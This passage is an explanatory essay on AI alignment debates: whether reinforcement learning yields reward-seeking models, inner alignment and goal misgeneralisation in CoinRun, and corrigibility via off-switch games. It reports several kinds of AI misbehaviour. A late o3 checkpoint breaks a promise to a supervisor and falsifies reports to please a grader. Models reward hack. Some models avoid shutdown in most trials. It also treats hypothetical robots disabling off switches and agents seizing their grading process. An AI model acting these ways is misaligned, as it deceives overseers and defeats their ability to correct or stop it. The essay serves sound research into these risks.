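Turner and Cohen agree about how the idealised planner would behave. Turner was asked about AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to maximise reward using a vast range of possible world-models. He replied that it would kill everyone and then control its own reward forever, unless its reward was something like a constant. He denies only that AIXI resembles real systems. In 2023 he added a note that his essay is about *model-free* policy gradient methods, in which designers don't build in a world-model for planning.

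The term "reinforcement learning agent" hides this difference. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the 2022 paper, describes such agents as learning how their rewards depend on their actions and then choosing actions to maximise expected future reward. Anything that fits this description seeks reward by definition. Turner uses the term for any agent trained by reinforcement learning, which can include a network that always picks up socks without predicting anything.

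We can apply the subscript gambit by splitting "RL agent" into two terms. An "RL agent₁" is a system that chooses actions with the planning formula, and an "RL agent₂" is a system produced by policy gradient training. Under Cohen's other assumptions, an advanced RL agent₁ will interfere with its reward, and Turner doesn't dispute this. The policy gradient formula doesn't imply that an RL agent₂ will do the same. The remaining disagreement is about whether a sufficiently advanced RL agent₂ would behave like an RL agent₁.

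In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen argues that a trained system would seek reward. He accepts that a chess program could earn superhuman amounts of reward just by trying to win at chess. But suppose a system has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with only 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must use its first few rewards in each game to work out what earns points, and then do more of that. Cohen calls this deliberately optimising reward. He concludes that a system that earns a lot of reward in a wide variety of settings must be able to do this, and would probably find that the same approach works elsewhere too.

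Cohen also thinks Turner relies too much on comparisons with people. Most people don't devote their lives to maximising dopamine, but they have many innate drives, such as sexual attraction. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about a machine that learned everything from reward. One commenter thought Cohen had misread Turner's related work, which does allow for innate reward circuits.

Cohen and Turner also mean different things by optimising reward. A player might study the score to learn how a game works and then try hard to raise it, but be unwilling to edit the file that stores it. This player deliberately optimises reward in Cohen's sense but isn't a reward optimizer in Turner's. A commenter similarly argued that someone who wants to win a game doesn't want points from cheating. Cohen had answered a related objection by arguing that the player's deeper motives don't matter. If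 Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, we could predict that he would be arrested without knowing why he wanted to get in.

This reply assumes that the player would still pursue the score when cheating was possible, which the commenter denied. Cohen's video games show that a capable system has to learn from reward, but not that it would choose reward over success if it could have only one.

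### The two-armed bandit

The writer Gwern objected that Turner's conclusion doesn't follow even for model-free policy gradient training. Gwern's example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. At first the left lever pays and the right one doesn't.

Suppose we use a policy gradient method to train a simple network that has no memory and receives no input. It learns to pull the left arm every time. We then freeze its parameters and swap the arms. The network keeps pulling the left arm forever, although it now earns nothing. Even if we resumed training, it might change slowly, because the updates would first have to undo what it had learned. This network fits Turner's account, because training made a rewarded action more likely without making the network pursue reward.

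Now suppose we use the same method to train a *recurrent* network, which carries information from one step to the next. It receives a record of its past rewards, and we swap the arms from time to time during training. We then freeze its parameters and swap the arms again. The network pulls the wrong arm perhaps five times, then switches to the other one. Because its parameters are frozen, the training algorithm can't have caused the switch, so the network must have learned its own way to respond to reward.

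The delay makes sense if the arms don't pay every time. Suppose the good arm pays half the time, the bad arm never pays, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that someone has just swapped them. The odds of a swap start at 1 to 19 and double with each failure. After four failures they are 16 to 19, and after five they are 32 to 19, so an ideal player would change arms then. Gwern argues that training can produce a network that in effect does this calculation, because networks that do it get more reward. If we gave the network a signal that showed which arm was good, it could learn to change arms without any failures.

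A model-free training algorithm can produce a network that models its environment. "Model-free" describes the algorithm the designers built. Gwern compares this algorithm to evolution, which doesn't plan but produced people who do. Even *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021), which classes policy gradient learners as model-free, notes that they still encode predictions about how actions lead to reward. Conversely, a planner might discover a good strategy for the bandit, and its designers could then replace the planner with a one-line rule that changes arms after enough failures.

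The policy gradient formula is the same for both networks, so we can't use it alone to predict which kind of policy training will produce. That also depends on what the network can remember, what information it receives, and whether the training tasks reward it for adapting. Language models can adapt in a similar way. A model working on a long programming task, for example, can see earlier test results and try a different approach while its parameters stay the same.

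The recurrent network still isn't clearly a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Its whole task is to pull the arm that gives reward, so seeking reward and doing the task lead to the same behavior. We could distinguish them by adding a third arm that gives no reward but writes a 1 in the network's record of rewards. We can't tell from the original example whether the network would pull it.

### Testing language models for reward-seeking

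Turner has since conceded that his argument didn't account for the fact that language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, whereas the robot in his example formed its habits before it learned about the button. A language model's reasoning could therefore involve reward early in reinforcement learning, and training could reinforce that reasoning. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, although he still doesn't expect them to arise spontaneously.

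Researchers can't tell whether a model seeks reward just by watching it behave well. If the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards what the developers want, then a model that tries to please the grader will behave the same way as one that tries to please the developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these models apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can seek reward in some situations and not in others, and a habit that happens to earn reward doesn't count as reward-seeking.

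The definition suggests changing what a model believes about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes. To do this, the researchers trained models on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented the new belief as fact. They did not just state it in the prompt, because the model might not have believed it, or might have recognised a test and acted accordingly. The documents covered only what people and graders wanted, because a model that read about other AI systems acting on those wishes might have imitated them.

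The researchers' first documents described only one party's wishes, and this didn't work. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain style of code, inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite sets of documents. For instance, one copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and the leadership prefers double, and the other learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, they will use different quotation marks.

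To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for two versions, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

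They then applied the method to four *checkpoints* of OpenAI's o3 model (copies saved at different points in training). The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more strongly than earlier ones, though the increase was smaller and less certain on some sets than on others. When the documents described conflicts between users, the leadership and EU law, without mentioning the grader, the results changed much less between checkpoints. This makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents.

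In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
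|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint sometimes gave reasons for its choice. In one transcript, it noted that the leadership considers any broken commitment a failure and that the grader runs tests that would fail if it stopped, then decided to make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript as an illustration, so it may not be typical. But they found a similar pattern in a second experiment, in which a model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed.

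They also tested models that other researchers had trained to *reward hack*, or cheat on tests to get a higher score. Reward hacking doesn't prove that a model seeks reward, because the model could have learned a narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests. In gpt-oss-120b, however, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

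These results settle part of the dispute by showing that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose behaviour depends heavily on what it believes the grader rewards. The fact that reward is a weight on updates therefore doesn't rule out reward-seeking. Turner never said in his essay that reward-seeking was impossible, but he said he saw no strong reason to focus on the hypothesis, and there is now a much better reason to. The results don't show that all reinforcement learning has this effect, since the early checkpoint was much less sensitive to the grader.

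It is harder to say whether the late checkpoint is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time and left the task unfinished, which looks like choosing reward over task completion. But it might have treated honesty as part of the task. It also never had a chance to pursue reward alone, for example by overwriting its own score. A model can try hard to satisfy a grader and still not try to tamper with it. Turner has pointed to an earlier experiment at Anthropic in which a model could modify its own reward function and did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

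### Reward as an end or as a means

Højmark and colleagues distinguish *terminal* reward-seekers, which pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, from *instrumental* ones, which pursue it for another purpose, such as keeping their developers from modifying them. Both kinds would change their behaviour if they came to believe that the grader rewarded something else, so their experiments don't separate the two. The late checkpoint's 87% and 9% are compatible with either.

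The difference matters most when the grader loses its power over the model. An instrumental reward-seeker would then have no reason to keep pleasing the grader and could pursue its underlying goals instead. A terminal reward-seeker would still want approval and, in the extreme case, might try to seize control of the grading process, as in Cohen's argument.

Researchers could try to distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seekers by using artificial documents to convince a model that a grader will score its work, but that nobody will ever see the score or use it to train or select models. A terminal reward-seeker should still do what the grader rewards, while an instrumental one should stop. But the test could mislead them, because a model that had learned to please graders as a means to something else might keep doing it out of habit.

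## Behaviour or internal structure: the dispute about inner alignment

Terminal and instrumental reward-seekers can pass the same tests for different internal reasons, so it matters whether a definition covers a model's behaviour or its internal structure. *Inner alignment* roughly means getting a model that pursues the objective its developers trained it on, while *outer alignment* means choosing the right objective. Some researchers define inner alignment by what a model does in new situations, and others by the kind of computation it performs, so they can watch the same agent play the same game and disagree about whether inner alignment has failed.

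### The original definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gave both terms their best-known definitions. It calls a system an *optimizer* if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. Behaviour alone doesn't make something an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the person who designed it did the searching.

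A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If the trained network also searches, for example by comparing plans before it acts, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer*. The training algorithm selects networks using the *base objective*, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected total reward. The network selects plans using its *mesa-objective*, which no programmer specified. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers want, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

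Suppose every door in a set of training mazes is red, and an agent gets a reward for reaching a door. An agent that searches for routes to doors will earn the same reward as one that searches for routes to red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the two agents will go to different places. Hubinger and colleagues call the agent that looks for red things *pseudo-aligned*. In an extreme case, *deceptive alignment*, an agent understands the base objective and pursues it during training just to prevent training from changing its own objective.

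Under this definition, a model that doesn't search has no mesa-objective, so it is neither inner aligned nor inner misaligned. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that nobody had a general, precise definition of an optimizer, and that researchers could see little of what happens inside a neural network. Both problems made it hard to tell whether a particular model was a mesa-optimizer.

### Hubinger's implications and Shah's alternative

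People soon began to use "inner alignment" for models that might not search at all. Evan Hubinger tried to sort out the terms in 2020 in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, which links six properties by implications. The definitions, which *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* restates, are roughly these:

- *Impact alignment*: the agent doesn't take actions that we would judge to be bad or dangerous.
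- *Intent alignment*: the best policy for the agent's *behavioural objective*, the objective it appears to pursue, would be impact aligned.
- *Capability robustness*: the agent performs well on its behavioural objective even in situations unlike its training.
- *Outer alignment*: any model that performed optimally on the training objective, with perfect training and unlimited data, would be intent aligned.
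- *Objective robustness*: the best policy for the behavioural objective accords with the base objective.
- *Inner alignment*: the agent is a mesa-optimizer, and the best policy for its mesa-objective accords with the base objective.

Hubinger's implications are:

inner alignment → objective robustness

outer alignment and objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment and capability robustness → impact alignment

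For Hubinger, inner alignment implies objective robustness, but not the reverse. A model that followed fixed rules without searching could have objective robustness, but he wouldn't call it inner aligned.

Rohin Shah prefers to divide the problem by situation. He calls an objective outer aligned if it produces the behaviour people want on the training data. The remaining problem is making sure the model also behaves acceptably everywhere else, whether or not it searches. One advantage is that developers can check what a model does in training, but not what it would do with unlimited data.

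### One reward, two verdicts

The two definitions of "outer aligned" differ when a designer wants an agent to collect the coin in each level of a video game but rewards it for reaching the end of the level, where the coin always is during training. Under Shah's definition the reward is outer aligned, because an agent that earns it in training also collects the coin. Under Hubinger's it isn't, because an agent that optimised the reward perfectly would run past a coin in the middle of a level. If the trained agent later runs past such a coin, Hubinger would blame the reward and Shah would blame the way the agent generalised.

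Now suppose the designer rewards the agent for touching the coin and leaves the levels as they are. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) note that the two rewards are equal in all such levels. The training program therefore receives the same numbers, and if it also makes the same random choices, it will produce the same network. But under Hubinger's definition, the reward is now outer aligned, so the same mistake by the same network must have a different cause.

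A reward's value in levels that the agent never plays can't affect its training, which may seem to favour Shah's approach. But the designer can use Hubinger's distinction to decide what to do next. Adding levels with the coin in other places would help if the reward is for the coin, but if the reward is for reaching the end, it would only train the agent to keep ignoring the coin.

Some researchers also count the choice of training levels as part of outer alignment. They would blame the outer setup in both versions, because the training levels never separated the coin from the end of the level. Critics reply that no training environment exactly matches the real world, so nearly every failure after training would count as an outer alignment failure under this usage.

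### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the version with the correct reward in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward only for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents on a wide variety of computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

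An agent that ignores coins will still run into some by accident. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that switched at random between three ways of moving right. They think the trained agent's small advantage came from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

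Whether this is inner misalignment depends on the definition. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses "inner misalignment" for a gap between the objective that developers train on and the objective that best describes the model's behaviour. The CoinRun agent clearly has such a gap. Nobody can tell from its behaviour whether it is inner misaligned under the 2019 definition. The agent might compare possible routes to the right-hand wall, or it might have learned only a set of reflexes, such as jumping at gaps and otherwise moving right. Langosco and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated mesa-optimization.

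In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) describe an analysis of the internal features of a CoinRun model that others had already studied. In ordinary levels, one feature seemed to detect coins. When the coin was placed randomly, several features responded to coins as well as other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins in every context. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive. Jacob Hilton, who had helped to develop the analysis tools, pointed out that the test levels also came from a slightly different version of the game. Even a clear coin detector wouldn't have shown whether the model searched for routes.

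In another experiment, which had a clearer result, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent's network has two outputs: an *actor*, which chooses the next action, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. The agent kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, although the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The actor seemed to aim for the right and the critic for the wall, and neither aimed for the coin. Anyone comparing "the model's internal objective" with the reward would first have to say which part of the network they mean.

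### An objective that no agent can fail

Hubinger's scheme distinguishes an agent that pursues the wrong objective from one that pursues its objective badly. But this distinction can disappear under the 2019 paper's formal definition of the behavioural objective, which is whatever *perfect inverse reinforcement learning* would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from an agent's behaviour a reward function that the behaviour maximises, and as Shah's twitching robot showed, some function will fit any behaviour. If a CoinRun agent jumps into the lava, then by this definition its objective was to jump into the lava, and it succeeded. No agent could fail at its own objective, so every agent would have capability robustness, and every failure would be due to the wrong objective.

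Hubinger and colleagues recognised this problem, remarking that a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. They thought the behavioural objective would be more meaningful for systems that really search.

The obvious fixes also have problems. If we let inverse reinforcement learning allow for mistakes, we have to decide whether the jump into the lava was a mistake or a strange preference. If we infer the objective from behaviour in training alone, many objectives fit, including both "get the coin" and "go right".

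Armstrong and colleagues give a formal definition that has the same weakness. An agent trained on a reward R misgeneralises its goal if, for some other reward R′, it acts like an R′-maximiser both in training and in new environments, while an R-maximiser would act that way only in training. An agent that does well in training but gets stuck in new levels meets this definition, even though it has simply stopped working, because R′ can be a reward for whatever the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues say in words that the agent must keep its capabilities, but their formula doesn't include this condition.

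Langosco and colleagues avoid the collapse by comparing how well a path is explained by an agent pursuing some reward from a fixed list and by a "device" following a rule without pursuing anything. They tested the method on a small grid, where each reward on the list was for reaching one particular square. The method gave a probability of over 99% that a policy that went to where the goal used to be was an agent, and about 7% for a policy that got stuck. The method works because the list contains only simple rewards, not arbitrary ones like R′. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a sensible list for a complicated environment is hard, and that the calculations soon become impractical.

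Shah and colleagues define capability separately from behaviour. A model is capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with training a new model. A goal misgeneralises when the model is capable of the intended task in a new setting but its behaviour there fits some other goal. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing points, which they count as goal misgeneralisation. They call their definition of capability provisional, and it depends on how much tuning counts as "quick".

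### New names for old problems

Langosco and colleagues first called the CoinRun result an "objective robustness failure", partly so that nobody would think they had found a mesa-optimizer. Jbkjr and Langosco announced the experiments in June 2021. On the same day, they published a comparison of Hubinger's "objective-focused" approach with Shah's "generalisation-focused" one and called on researchers to agree on a common vocabulary.

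*Re-Define Intent Alignment?* soon proposed defining intent alignment by the mesa-objective instead of the behavioural objective. The motive was dread of explaining Hubinger's scheme to beginners, who expect inner and outer alignment to form a pair. Under the new definition, inner and outer alignment would jointly imply intent alignment, and objective robustness would no longer appear in the diagram. But this definition works only for models that have a mesa-objective. One commenter objected that people act intentionally even though they may have no such explicit objective, so a definition of intent should cover messier cases too.

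None of the diagrams became standard, but the name "goal misgeneralisation" did. Shah suggested it, and Langosco and colleagues adopted it so that the same phenomenon wouldn't have two names. It has since become common in reports for wider audiences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts it with "goal misspecification" and uses the coin as its example. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to any learned policy that behaves as its developers intend during training but pursues a different objective afterwards. Neither definition requires the model to search.

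The new vocabulary is ambiguous too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that misalignment comes either from an incorrect specification, which leads to "specification gaming", or from underspecification, which leads to goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead lists underspecification as a common cause of goal mis-specification, and attributes goal misgeneralisation to limited training data. Two researchers who agreed that a specification was incomplete could therefore classify the resulting failure differently.

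Classifying a failure can also depend on facts about training that nobody recorded. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early chatbot trained on human feedback, once gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its trainers had mostly rewarded informative answers to harmless questions, and that the model wrongly generalised this to harmful ones. But the trainers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded the advice on stealing too. In that case the feedback was wrong, and the goal didn't misgeneralise.

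Hubinger's usage has also moved towards Shah's. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he describes inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models don't generalise in misaligned ways. He adds that models should behave well "for the right reasons", so that developers can trust them in situations the developers can't check. That phrase still refers to something inside the model, but not necessarily to a search. He also describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, which neither of the earlier definitions mentions.

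### Will future systems contain explicit goals?

If Hubinger and Shah stopped using "inner alignment", they could agree about what happened in CoinRun and about the danger of deception. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has an undesired goal and behaves well in training only because it knows that people might otherwise shut it down. They don't assume that the model searches for ways to achieve its goal. The remaining dispute is whether advanced systems will contain explicit goals and search for ways to achieve them.

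Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that varied training environments would favour search. In their model, training can spend P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates, and the system will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. The training algorithm spends f(x) bits to produce a network that can do x bits of searching for itself, and divides the rest equally between the N situations. The total for each situation is then

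(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². The best value of x is then 1 with 2 kinds of situation and 5 with 10 kinds. The network's own searching is more useful when there is more variety, because the network can direct all of this effort at the situation it is in. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They thought the existing systems closest to mesa-optimizers were networks that learn to adapt while their parameters stay fixed, like the one that switches levers in the two-armed bandit.

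In the 2021 discussion of *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, one commenter wrote that neither he nor Shah expected mesa-optimizers to appear in practice. He thought a mixture of competing heuristics and partial goals might determine what a model does. Another commenter was surprised, because Shah had seemed to expect mesa-optimizers two years earlier.

By 2025, Hubinger thought it increasingly unlikely that a model would become a coherent misaligned agent just from learning to predict text. His greatest concern was still reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. In early 2024 he had put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25%. He expected that enough of this training would produce coherent agents with long-term goals, but thought developers had done too little of it to test the prediction.

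The answer affects how developers should check their systems. If a model has one explicit goal, developers could try to find it and compare it with what they want. If many heuristics determine its behaviour, there may be no single goal to find, and developers would have to test the model in a much wider range of situations. Researchers could investigate this in a CoinRun agent by looking for an internal representation of its target and changing it. The agent probably had an explicit goal if one change made it go to the coin instead of the wall in all kinds of levels, and plan new routes to get there, but probably not if researchers had to change its response to each kind of level separately.

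## What is assumed about people and the model: the dispute about corrigibility

Developers who can't be sure what goal a model has still want to be able to switch it off. Some researchers argue that an AI system will accept being switched off if it is uncertain about what people want. Others reply that uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Both sides have mathematical results, which are compatible because they depend on different assumptions about the person at the switch and about how accurately the designers have described human preferences to the system. The two sides also use *corrigible*, which roughly means willing to accept correction, for different properties.

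### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to protect its off switch, because it usually can't achieve that goal when switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a way to remove this reason. In their game, the robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it doesn't know how much the person would value a certain action, such as throwing out a pile of old papers. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

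Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person never makes a mistake, the person allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore waits and leaves the person able to switch it off. Even if the robot assigned probability 0.99 to the action being good, waiting would be worth 9.9 and acting 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

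Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e, which beats acting only if e is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. In the example, a β of 10 gives a 27% chance of error, and waiting is worth 3.3. If β is 40, the chance of error is 44% and waiting is worth only 1.6, less than the 2 the robot gets by bypassing the person. Sometimes a robot should bypass the person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

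By contrast, a robot wrongly certain that the action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and 10 − 10e from waiting, so it gains nothing by waiting and expects to lose if the person can make mistakes. If the person reaches for the switch, the robot will attribute this to human error. Designers can't fix this just by making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

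### What "corrigible" means

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already asked for something more demanding. In their definition, a corrigible system

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates.

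A corrigible system has to cooperate with whatever its creators regard as a correction, even if they gave it the wrong goal. Soares and colleagues had considered using uncertainty to achieve this and rejected it. In their example, programmers build a system to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system investigates whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction, and resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them. It is uncertain about which drug to use, but not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

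Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the corrigible agents in that paper as agents that let people switch them off. This description covers only part of the first requirement and leaves out mistakes by the designers.

Paul Christiano uses "corrigible" more broadly. In a 2017 essay, he said he wanted AI systems that would help him work out whether he had built the right system, correct his mistakes, stay informed and keep control of his resources. He expected that a system would be corrigible if it tried to do what its user currently wanted, because users generally want this kind of help. A robot that silently waits for someone to press a button might satisfy Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but Christiano would want it to warn its owner about problems the owner hadn't noticed.

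Recent papers have given "incorrigibility" further meanings. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) calls a system structurally incorrigible if it has modified itself in a way that stops it from learning from correction, for example by discarding its concept of consent because the concept didn't help it earn reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses "incorrigibility" for a limit on what a robot can infer. If picking up a sponge is the best first step for both washing the dishes and cleaning the bath, a robot that sees someone pick one up can't become certain which they intend. A robot that is incorrigible in this sense might still obey every request to shut down.

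### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) tested what happens when designers make a mistake. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to satisfy preferences that only the person knows. In Carey's first example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows what the risky action is worth and can advise the robot. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, in which case the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

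A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because both 2 and 54 are greater than 1. In 5% of games, the action is really worth −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Nobody can gain more than 2 in the other games, so the average is negative however well the person plays.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects to do more good by carrying on. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey, the person can recommend the safe action first and shutdown afterwards. This gives 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid situations in which the switch works if it can. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would still work if the rest of the program contained serious errors. The robot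 would also need to have no incentive to remove it.

### Learning what the person knows

Yudkowsky raised a different problem, known as *fully updated deference*. The robot in the off-switch game waits because the person knows something it doesn't, but a more capable robot might find this out in another way. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time, so waiting has an expected value of 5. Suppose the robot can instead disable the switch, study the person until it is certain what they want, and then act only if the action is good. This has an expected value of 6, or 5.5 after subtracting 0.5 for the effort of studying the person, so the robot will disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. In their game, the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from what they do with the switch.

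The person in this example gets 5.5 instead of 5, so they have nothing to complain about if the preferences the robot considers possible include their real ones. Otherwise the robot can study people indefinitely and still end up with the wrong answer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that tries to satisfy human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. People could correct it about the colour, but not about the paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to specify a starting point from which a system would reliably learn what people really want, so we would still need corrigibility in the stronger sense.

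### Compatible results

| Case | The person | The robot's account of human preferences | Does the robot accept shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch theorem | Never errs | Uncertain but accurate | Yes |
| Off-switch game with mistakes | Sometimes errs | Uncertain but accurate | Only if errors are rare enough |
| Carey's example | Can follow any strategy | Uncertain, with a sign error | Not if the robot is faulty |
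| Fully updated deference | Sometimes errs | Uncertain, but the robot can learn more without the switch | Not if learning elsewhere is worth more |

These results are compatible, even though the first can be shortened to "uncertainty solves shutdown" and the last two to "uncertainty doesn't solve shutdown." Carey says explicitly that the off-switch theorem applies if the designers have made no errors, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

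The subscript gambit separates the two claims. A system is corrigible₁ if it accepts shutdown when its account of human preferences is accurate, and corrigible₂ if it accepts shutdown even when its designers have made a serious mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how uncertainty can make a robot corrigible₁ if the person is reliable enough. Carey showed that the same robot might not be corrigible₂.

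The remaining disagreement is about which assumptions will hold for real systems. Carey thinks a robot would have to be uncertain "about all things that could possibly matter", and that no computer could do the necessary calculations. Someone more optimistic might expect designers to get close enough, or a capable system to suspect that its designers had made mistakes.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this analysis treats an irrational person as someone trying to make things as bad as possible for themselves. They model people who reason well within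 limits, and prove that a robot will stay under such a person's supervision only if it tracks its uncertainty about what the person wants instead of relying on a single best guess.

Benavoli and colleagues also explain how training could make people seem less reliable than they are. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer without letting them say they can't compare the two. Someone who has to choose anyway may choose differently next time, and the robot will count this as an error. In the off-switch game, that would raise the robot's estimate of e and weaken its reason to wait.

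Experiments on language models bear only indirectly on the remaining disagreement. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes one in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models always complied if the instructions also explained how to shut down. These results suggest that some resistance comes from unclear instructions. They don't show what a model would do if it understood the request but was badly wrong about what people wanted.

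Researchers could test this with a method like the one in *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts shutdown requests at different points in recordings of models at work. If they chose recordings in which the model had misunderstood its user, they could see whether the model still stopped when asked.

### Splitting the word into several properties

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, replace "corrigible" with several exact properties. Their main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. They write H = 0 if the user asks it to shut down, S = 0 if it and any systems it has created do shut down, and U for how good the result is for the user, where 0 is neutral. They then define three properties:

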